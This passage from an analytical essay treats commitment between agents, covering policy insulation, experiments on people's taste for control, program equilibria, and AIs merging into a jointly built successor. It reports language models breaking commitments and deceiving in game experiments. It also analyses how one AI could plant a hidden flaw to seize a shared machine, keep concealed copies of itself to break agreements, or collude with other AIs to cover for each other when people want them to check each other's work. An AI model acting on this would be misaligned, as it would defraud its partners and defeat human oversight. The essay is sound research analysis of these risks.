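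Political parties can't sell their influence piece by piece, but a party in office can make its policies hard to undo, which the political scientist Terry Moe called insulation. The party can write detailed rules into a law, staff an agency with professionals who defend their independence, limit political oversight or give the courts a larger role. These measures also prevent the party from adapting the policy later, so the agency works less well than it could.

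Moe thought that uncertainty about future elections drives parties to insulate their policies. The political scientist Rui de Figueiredo, in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001), pointed out that the amount of uncertainty varies. In the United States after the Second World War, either party could expect to win office, while in Japan one party governed without interruption from 1955 to 1992. He argued that uncertainty can make cooperation easier, and that when uncertainty is low, only the weaker side insulates its policies.

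In Powell's summary of the model, party A wins office with probability γ in each period, and otherwise party B does. The winner carries out its own policy and may overturn the other's. A party gets 1 in a period when only its own policy is in force, 0 when only the other party's is, and β, which is between 0 and 1, when both are.

If each party always overturns the other's policy, A averages γ and B averages 1 − γ. If neither does, both average close to β. Patient parties can therefore sustain mutual restraint if β is above both γ and 1 − γ, because each would do worse if they went back to overturning each other's policies.

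When a party first takes office, it can also lock in its policy. The other party can then never remove it, but the policy keeps only a fraction α of its value. The table uses β = 0.6 and α = 0.8.

| A's chance of office | What the parties do | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Each overturns the other's policy | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | A locks its policy in, and B doesn't | 0.51 | 0.54 |
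| 0.1 | Both show restraint | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | Both show restraint | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | Both lock their policies in | 0.48 | 0.48 |

When A is weak, both parties would prefer mutual restraint to the outcome when A locks in its policy. But B can't credibly promise restraint, because it could average 0.90 by overturning an unprotected policy, and A would govern too rarely to punish it. So A locks in its policy while it can, even though this makes the policy less useful. B has no reason to do the same, because it is in office so often that a flexible policy serves it better.

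When the chances are even, each party can punish the other, so restraint is credible. Both parties might still lock in their policies if each expects the other to. De Figueiredo found more generally that as uncertainty increases, the parties more often either both lock in their policies or both refrain.

Powell reports that de Figueiredo found support for this theory in American states. De Figueiredo and a colleague studied when states adopted administrative procedures acts, and in separate work he studied when they gave governors the power to veto single budget items. Both measures help a legislature's current majority protect its policies. The evidence concerns the timing of these reforms, so it can't show directly what legislators feared.

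Insulation has an advantage over Ben's veto because A doesn't have to act after a breach, so the protection works even if A never returns to office. But it needs obstacles that the next government can't simply remove. Moe and a co-author argued that it lasts in the United States because several bodies can each block a new law. In a parliamentary system, a majority with full control can repeal the protection along with the policy. Insulation therefore restrains a strong opponent but not one with decisive power.

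### Whether people keep too much control

Ben's caution at δ = 0.3 makes sense, because Ana would take anything beyond 9.8 units. Experiments suggest that people also hold on to control when they aren't relying on a promise.

Fehr and colleagues ran their card game mainly with students in Zurich. In the main sessions, each principal played ten rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner. Giving away the right to decide was binding, and the agent promised nothing in return. The researchers ran four versions, varying how much each player got from the other's favourite card. A principal who cared only about average earnings should always have given the right away in two of the versions and never in the other two.

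| Value of the agent's favourite to the principal | Value of the principal's favourite to the agent | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's points after keeping control | Principal's points after delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

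In the last version, principals who delegated earned about 45% more than those who didn't. Their agents also did better, averaging 18.1 points against 15.9. Even so, 40% of the principals in this version never delegated.

Those who delegated may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their earnings, so the researchers asked all principals how hard they expected the agent to search. In the last version, 92% of the decisions to keep control were mistakes by the principal's own estimate, assuming the principal would have searched sensibly after delegating. The figure was 75% assuming the principal would have stopped searching altogether, so pessimism about the agents can't explain these choices.

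Inexperience explains only part of the result. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, the rate rose at first but averaged only 56.5% over the last 25 rounds.

Fehr and colleagues think that people dislike being overruled. A principal who gives up control and then finds the best card has to watch the agent choose another one. Principals were less likely to delegate after a round in which this happened than after one in which they found nothing and received the same payoff. In another version of the experiment, the player without control couldn't search, and so could never be overruled. Principals delegated 67.1% of the time in that version, compared with 41.3% in a similar version where they could be overruled, even though delegating paid better there.

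They trace this dislike to regret, since a principal who finds the best card after delegating can see what they would have gained by keeping control. Principals who turned down more small gambles in a separate task also delegated less often, as this explanation predicts. But people may turn down such gambles because they dislike losing money, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two versions.

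Losing control also affected effort. Agents without the right to decide didn't search at all in 28.5% to 50.3% of cases, depending on the version, even though a small search cost almost nothing. An agent that takes full control of a pool may therefore lose some of the other agent's useful work, even if it delivers what it promised.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the taste for control more directly. Principals first stated how much effort an agent would have to promise before they would hand over a decision. This gave two gambles that each principal considered equally good, one with control and one without. Later, the same people put a cash value on each gamble when no decision came with it. Someone who cares only about money should value the two equally. Most people put a higher value on the gamble that had come without control, on average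 by about 17%, so they had been willing to accept a worse gamble to decide for themselves.

João Ferreira and colleagues, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, ran experiments in France and Japan to find out why people value decision rights for their own sake. They separated the desires for power over others, independence from others and self-reliance. Only the desire for self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. *The Delegation of Decision Rights* (2016), an experiment on superiors and subordinates, found that superiors delegate less often than they should according to economic theory.

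The stakes in these decisions were small, and the average payment in the main sessions of the card game was about $35. People who risk losing a field or a country may behave differently. The results also come from people, so they don't show that a firm, a state or a machine would have the same preference.

### Telling a taste for control from distrust

Ben might keep grain that would produce more in the pool because he distrusts Ana or because he likes to control it, and an observer may not be able to tell which. If he distrusts her, a court that enforced her promise would lead him to hand over everything. If he simply likes having the grain in his own store, the court would make no difference, and Ana would have to offer him more for it.

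The experiment in Argentina shows how hard it is to separate the two motives. Distrust can't explain why some rulers turned down binding promises, but either poor offers or a taste for control could.

The two motives also differ in whether anything is lost. When Ben holds back grain out of distrust, both he and Ana would prefer an enforceable agreement to pool it, so the outcome is inefficient. If he values control itself, it belongs in his utility function, and keeping some of it may be efficient. The principals in the card game gave up points, but they may not have given up utility. Regret complicates this, since people may later wish they had cared less about being overruled.

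We can add a taste for control to the calculation for Ben's grain. Suppose that handing over a unit bothers him as much as losing a tenth of a unit. He then needs at least 1.1·t in return for lending t, so the condition becomes

t·(1.1 − δ) ≤ δ·40·√(t/30).

At δ = 0.3, the most he will lend falls from 9.8 units to 7.5, and the surplus before we count his discomfort falls from 22.9 to 20. If a court enforced Ana's promise, he wouldn't hold back any grain despite the same discomfort, because even the last unit he lends adds about two thirds of a unit to the pool. Keeping some control would be efficient only if his discomfort at lending that unit outweighed this gain.

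## Giving power to a jointly built agent

In the arrangements so far, either Ana or Ben controls the pool, or they divide it. They could instead build a third agent, check that it will serve their combined objective, and give it everything they own. Ana couldn't keep Ben's share, because she would never hold it.

### Trade or merge

Dai began with two companies that could gain by cooperating. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but increases *agency costs*, the costs of getting managers and employees to serve the owners rather than themselves. A company pays agency costs for as long as it exists.

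Dai thought merging would be much more attractive for two AIs facing the same choice. They would build a third AI whose only aim was to maximise the weighted average of their utility functions, so there would be no lasting agency costs. Each original AI would only have to check the new one during its construction. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single one.

The new AI would also average the two originals' beliefs. Critch's later result counts against this, since AIs with different beliefs would both expect to do better with an agent that shifts weight toward whichever of them predicts better.

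Dai thought that checking a new AI would be much easier than verifying what code an existing one is running, but did not argue the point at length. Suppose Ana is a program. She can show Ben source code, but he can't be sure that it controls her. She may have another version elsewhere, or run the code he saw only while he is watching. With a new agent, Ben can watch every part go in and insist on a design he understands. He can also keep his field until he is satisfied, so if the check fails, he loses only the surplus.

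### Who could cheat along the way

Dai left the details of the merger open. At a minimum, Ana and Ben would have to bargain over the weights, build the machine, transfer their fields to it and shut themselves down.

While the two agents bargain, each still has 30 units per period to fall back on, so either can safely reject a deal. But they can lie about their utility functions, and a machine that works as agreed would then act on the false ones.

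During construction, either could hide a flaw in the machine, such as a few lines of code that give Ana all the weight once it controls both fields. Suppose Ben would overlook such a flaw with probability m, and would call off the merger for good if he found it. An honest machine would give Ana 50 units per period. By planting the flaw, she would get 100 with probability m and 30 otherwise, so she gains by planting it if

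30 + 70m > 50,

that is, if m is above 2/7. Ben's inspection therefore has to catch such flaws at least five times in seven. The threat to walk away matters as much as the inspection. If Ben would simply have the flaw removed and carry on, Ana would still get 50 after he caught her, so she would have nothing to lose by trying. And Ben would want to carry on, because a repaired machine would give him 50 units instead of 30.

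Giving the fields to the machine is safer than handing a field to Ana strip by strip, because the machine can follow a rule to return whatever it has received unless both fields arrive by a certain date. Neither agent then gains by holding back, and it doesn't matter who goes first. A gradual transfer also lets them test the machine with small amounts, though a test won't reveal a flaw that takes effect only when the machine has everything.

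But the machine is vulnerable while it is still weak. When each agent has handed over land that yields 10 units, the machine, Ana and Ben each have 20. If Ana can seize the machine at that point, she will have 40 units to Ben's 20.

Shutting down the originals matters only if they could still interfere. Without land or allies, Ana is harmless even while running, unless she has kept a hidden store or a copy of herself that knows how to break into the machine.

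Dai also considered minds that can't build a joint successor but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could agree to adopt the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the changes. Groups could then merge into larger groups, but Dai saw that this might stop when only two were left, because nobody would remain to be the third party. Ana and Ben are in this position from the start. Building a machine helps them only if each can check it alone. If Ana understands machines much better than Ben does, he would again need a third party he trusts to check it for him.

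People outside the agreement can also prevent it. In a later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai points out that an AI that allows people to shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with an AI that doesn't. If Ana's owner could rewrite the machine after the transfer, Ben would in effect have given his field to that owner. The essay also disputes Robin Hanson's hope that people could retire comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots used the same laws among themselves as with people. Merged AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not rely on the AIs' need for law to protect them.

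### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have a formal model of promises that others can check by reading them. They usually explain it with the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In a common version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores higher by defecting, no matter what the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each.

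In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly. Each program receives the other's source code and then picks an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) illustrates this with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise.

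If both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate and get 3 points. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that if one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1 point. The game is played only once, so the players cooperate without any threat of later punishment. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

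CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two such programs will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Researchers have tried two main remedies:

- A program can look for a proof that the other will cooperate, and defect if it finds none. This seems circular when two such programs meet, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will. But Critch and two colleagues showed that both do cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. Cooper and colleagues warn that such proofs may be impossible to find when the other program is a large neural network.
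- A program can run a simulation of the other and copy what it does. To stop the two from simulating each other forever, each cooperates outright with a small probability ε. At ε = 0.05, the chain averages 19 nested simulations before one of them cooperates outright, and the cooperation then passes back up the chain. A player who always defects against such a program averages only 1.2 points.

Readable programs can also help when players have private information. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work showing that players can reach efficient outcomes by disclosing this information only under certain conditions.

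Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support an outcome if and only if some combination of strategies produces it and each player gets at least as much as the other could limit them to. Before Ben hands anything over, neither he nor Ana can force the other below 30 units, so an equal split of 50 each qualifies. Ben's program would hand over the grain if Ana's program was certain to pay him 50, and keep it otherwise.

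After the transfer, Ana can secure all 100 units whatever Ben's program does, so only (100, 0) qualifies. The programs therefore help Ben only if he and Ana submit them before the transfer and she can't replace hers afterwards. If she can replace it, she starts a new game in which Ben has nothing to offer. A program equilibrium assumes that the code Ben reads is the code that will run. Ana and Ben would build the machine to guarantee this.

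### Experiments with language models

Language models can read and write programs, so researchers have begun to test these ideas on them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code.

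This is above the five in seven that Ben needs, but it overstates how well the models would detect a flaw that Ana planted. The strategies came from a public library, and the people who wrote them weren't trying to fool a reader. Ana would design her flaw so that Ben would overlook it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deception and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. But honest types did not always survive when the researchers simulated many generations in which successful types became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the honest or the deceptive type. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the type told only to maximise its score displaced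 both.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studied a situation closer to Ana's, in which one player has all the power. A "dictator" either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or keeps them all. Each player has written its strategy in ordinary language, and the dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's text. A language model reads both texts and determines which choice the dictator's strategy implies.

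Nine strategies played each other and themselves in both roles. The winner, which shared only with strategies that would share with it, scored 59.1. A strategy that always shared scored 48.1, and one that always took everything came last with 40.4. Two other language models matched at least 96% of the first model's 81 decisions.

The selfish strategy lost because the players took turns as dictator. Glass measures utility as the logarithm of one plus the amount received, so sharing lowers the dictator's utility by about 0.7 and raises the recipient's by about 3.4. A player who will need the other's generosity in the next round should therefore share, but one who is always the dictator would lose the 0.7 every time and get nothing back. Glass introduces the game with a meeting between an advanced civilisation and a much weaker one, but the tournament supports sharing there only if the advanced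 civilisation might one day meet a stronger one that judges it by its strategy. Players also couldn't depart from their written strategies, so the game assumes the commitment that Ben is looking for.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting models to cooperate. Six models, each told to maximise its own points, played four games in which individual and joint interests conflict. In one version, players could hand their decision to a mediator, which then acted for everyone who had done so. The models proposed the mediators, voted on which to use, and knew in advance what the chosen one would do. In another, they could sign contracts to pay each other for particular actions.

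The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which the more successful models became more common.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| A record of each partner's past play | 32% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator | 70% | 100% |
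| Binding contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, a mediator, a binding contract or sufficiently long repeated play could each support full cooperation, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. The mediator resembles a jointly built agent, and the result suggests that current models can often design and use one. But the experimenters guaranteed that the mediator would work as intended and that no player could tamper with it or overpower it.

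Without such a guarantee, models' promises are unreliable. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often models broke their commitments over ten rounds of several games. In a game about sharing a common resource, Llama models broke about 10% of their commitments, GPT models 74% and Claude models 54%. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama and GPT models broke nearly all of them and Claude models about 27%. In a game about contributing to a public good, GPT models broke 97% in the first round and 5% in the last. So a model's record in one game is weak evidence of whether it will keep its word in another.

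### Doubts about merging in practice

A weighted average requires two utility functions, but a real AI may not have one that anybody can separate from the rest of it. Its aims may be spread through a neural network. They may also depend on the same concepts as its beliefs, so that they change as it learns. Ana and Ben might agree that their machine should maximise "harvests", but it might later replace this concept with a more accurate one that no longer matches what either of them wanted.

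Supporters of merging reply that the two AIs could merge without writing down their utility functions, by locating the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and training a new system on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Supporters also expect AIs with separable aims to outcompete others, because such AIs could merge and coordinate better. Both replies depend on facts about future systems that nobody knows yet. The second also assumes that an AI with separable aims would be about as capable as one without.

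Software may also escape punishment more easily than people do, because a program can copy itself to another computer and break its agreements from there, while a person has only one body to hide from the authorities. Merging partly solves this problem by replacing punishment with a transfer of resources, since a copy without resources can do little. But a copy may still have valuable knowledge, and an inspector can't confirm that no copies exist.

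Verification can also fail through an honest mistake. Because the machine will control both fields, such a mistake could make both agents lose everything they have, whereas if Ana takes over, at least she gets what she wants.

Even a successful merger may be bad for others. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that had only partial information about each other, and found that they cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma as that information increased. They see this partly as a danger, because people may want AIs to check each other's work, and AIs that can read each other may cover for each other instead.

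### When agents can commit but not agree

Even if all these technical problems are solved and the machine will reliably carry out any plan, its future owners may still fail to agree on one. *Collective Commitment* (Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici, 2016) shows this with three equally large groups of voters considering a moderate reform. If they pass it, there is an even chance that a more radical extension will turn out to be possible. The table gives each group's average payoff from three plans.

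| Plan | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass the reform and stop there | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Pass the reform and extend it if possible | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Without commitment, B and C will vote for the extension whenever it is possible. A foresees this and joins C in rejecting the reform.

The ability to commit brings the three groups no closer to a decision, because each plan loses to another by two groups to one. A and B prefer a commitment to stop after the moderate reform over the status quo. B and C would rather commit to extending the reform if possible, but A and C prefer the status quo to that commitment.

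Roessler and colleagues prove that, under a condition called *power consistency*, any plan that beats the outcome without commitment is part of such a cycle together with that outcome. Power consistency requires that whoever could decide a matter when it comes up also gets to decide between two plans that differ only on that matter. If the condition fails, there are preferences for which one plan beats all the others, including the outcome without commitment.

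The example involves uncertainty, but Roessler and colleagues also apply the result to politics in which power shifts predictably, as it does between Ana and Ben. Suppose the only possible payments are 50 units and nothing. Ben decides whether to hand over his grain, and Ana then decides whether to pay him. Power consistency would give each of them the same say over plans:

- Both prefer "hand over and pay" to "keep the grain".
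- Ana alone would decide between "hand over and pay" and "hand over and don't pay", and she would choose not to pay.
- Ben alone would decide between "hand over and don't pay" and "keep the grain", and he would keep it.

This is a cycle too, even though there are only two agents and nothing is uncertain.

Ben can avoid this by bargaining while he still has a veto. Ana then can't choose the plan without payment on her own, so power consistency fails and commitment can help. Roessler and colleagues describe such cases, in which some agents will have more power later than when the commitment is made, and note that commitment can protect future decisions from those agents. Bargaining won't help Ben if Ana is already strong enough to dictate the machine's design.

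Another remedy is to limit which plans the agents may propose. Roessler and colleagues consider requiring plans to treat similar agents alike. This would exclude a plan that gives Ana all 100 units, if she accepts that she and Ben are similar.

### Agreeing on a procedure instead

A more recent proposal is to give up the merged utility function. A weighted sum can give a whole cake to one agent, and it relies on reports that either agent might falsify. The agents could instead agree on a way of making decisions that each does best by following. Simple candidates include these:

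- Each agent has sole responsibility for one type of decision.
- A lottery picks a different agent for different decisions.
- The agents vote between two options.
- One agent chooses which of the others will decide.
- Different types of decision use different methods.

The best-known example is dividing a cake by letting one agent cut and the other choose. Suppose Ana and Ben inherit an orchard and a meadow. Ana values the orchard at 60 and the meadow at 40, and Ben values them at 30 and 70. If Ana knows nothing about Ben's tastes, she can protect herself by making two pieces that she values equally. One is five sixths of the orchard, and the other is the meadow plus the rest of the orchard. Ben takes the second, which is worth 75 to him, and Ana gets 50, without either of them having to report a utility function.

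If Ana knows Ben's values, however, she can do better by putting the orchard and slightly less than two sevenths of the meadow in one piece. Ben still chooses the other piece, which is worth just over 50 to him, and Ana gets a piece worth about 71 to her. The procedure guarantees each agent half the value by its own measure, but Ana gains more by finding out what Ben likes.

Supporters think procedures suit agents who can't foresee every decision they will face. Ana and Ben could bargain over a few methods instead of thousands of outcomes, and those methods would also cover problems they had never considered. But good procedures are hard to design, and the merged agent may have no single set of goals that would let others predict what it will do.

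Critics reply that every efficient merger behaves as if it maximised some weighted sum, so if a procedure gives a different result, Ana and Ben could both gain by replacing it. This is correct when the agents know each other's utility functions and can anticipate every situation. Otherwise, nobody may be able to identify the better agreement, and an agent that relies on the other's honesty may do worse than under a wasteful but safe procedure.

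### Procedures under decisive power

These procedures address the reporting constraint. To see whether they also meet the honouring constraint, suppose Ana and Ben adopt one and Ana later gains decisive power.

| Procedure | What Ana would have to accept |
|---|---|
| Each decides certain matters alone | Ben's decisions on his matters, even when she dislikes them |
| A lottery picks who decides | Ben's favourite outcome whenever the lottery picks him |
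| A vote, with a coin toss to break ties | The coin toss when it goes against her |
| One cuts and the other chooses | Ben's leaving with the piece he chose |

Ana can refuse all of these, and she will if she cares only about her own share. Letting one agent choose who decides doesn't help either, because it only makes sense with at least three agents, and Ana could overrule whoever was chosen. Even if each agent does best by following a procedure, that can stop being true once an agent can ignore the result.

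The first procedure still works if Ben physically controls the matters assigned to him, as he does when he keeps part of his field, but this retained control reduces the surplus. Otherwise, the agents need something stronger than either of them to carry out the procedure, which again means a jointly built machine.

Instead of maximising a weighted sum, the machine could run a procedure, such as holding a lottery or enforcing a division. This may make the machine easier to check, because a program for such a procedure can be short, while one that pursues a complicated objective in every possible situation is likely to be long and hard to understand.

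Suppose a machine that maximises the weighted sum would give Ana and Ben 50 units each, but Ben would catch a planted flaw only 60% of the time. Planting one would bring Ana 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58 units on average, which is more than 50, so Ben would refuse to merge and they would have 30 each. A simpler machine might waste some of the surplus and give them 45 each, but let Ben catch a flaw 90% of the time. Planting one would then bring Ana only 37 units on average, so she would build the machine honestly. Both would be better off with the simpler machine, as long as neither could later overpower it.
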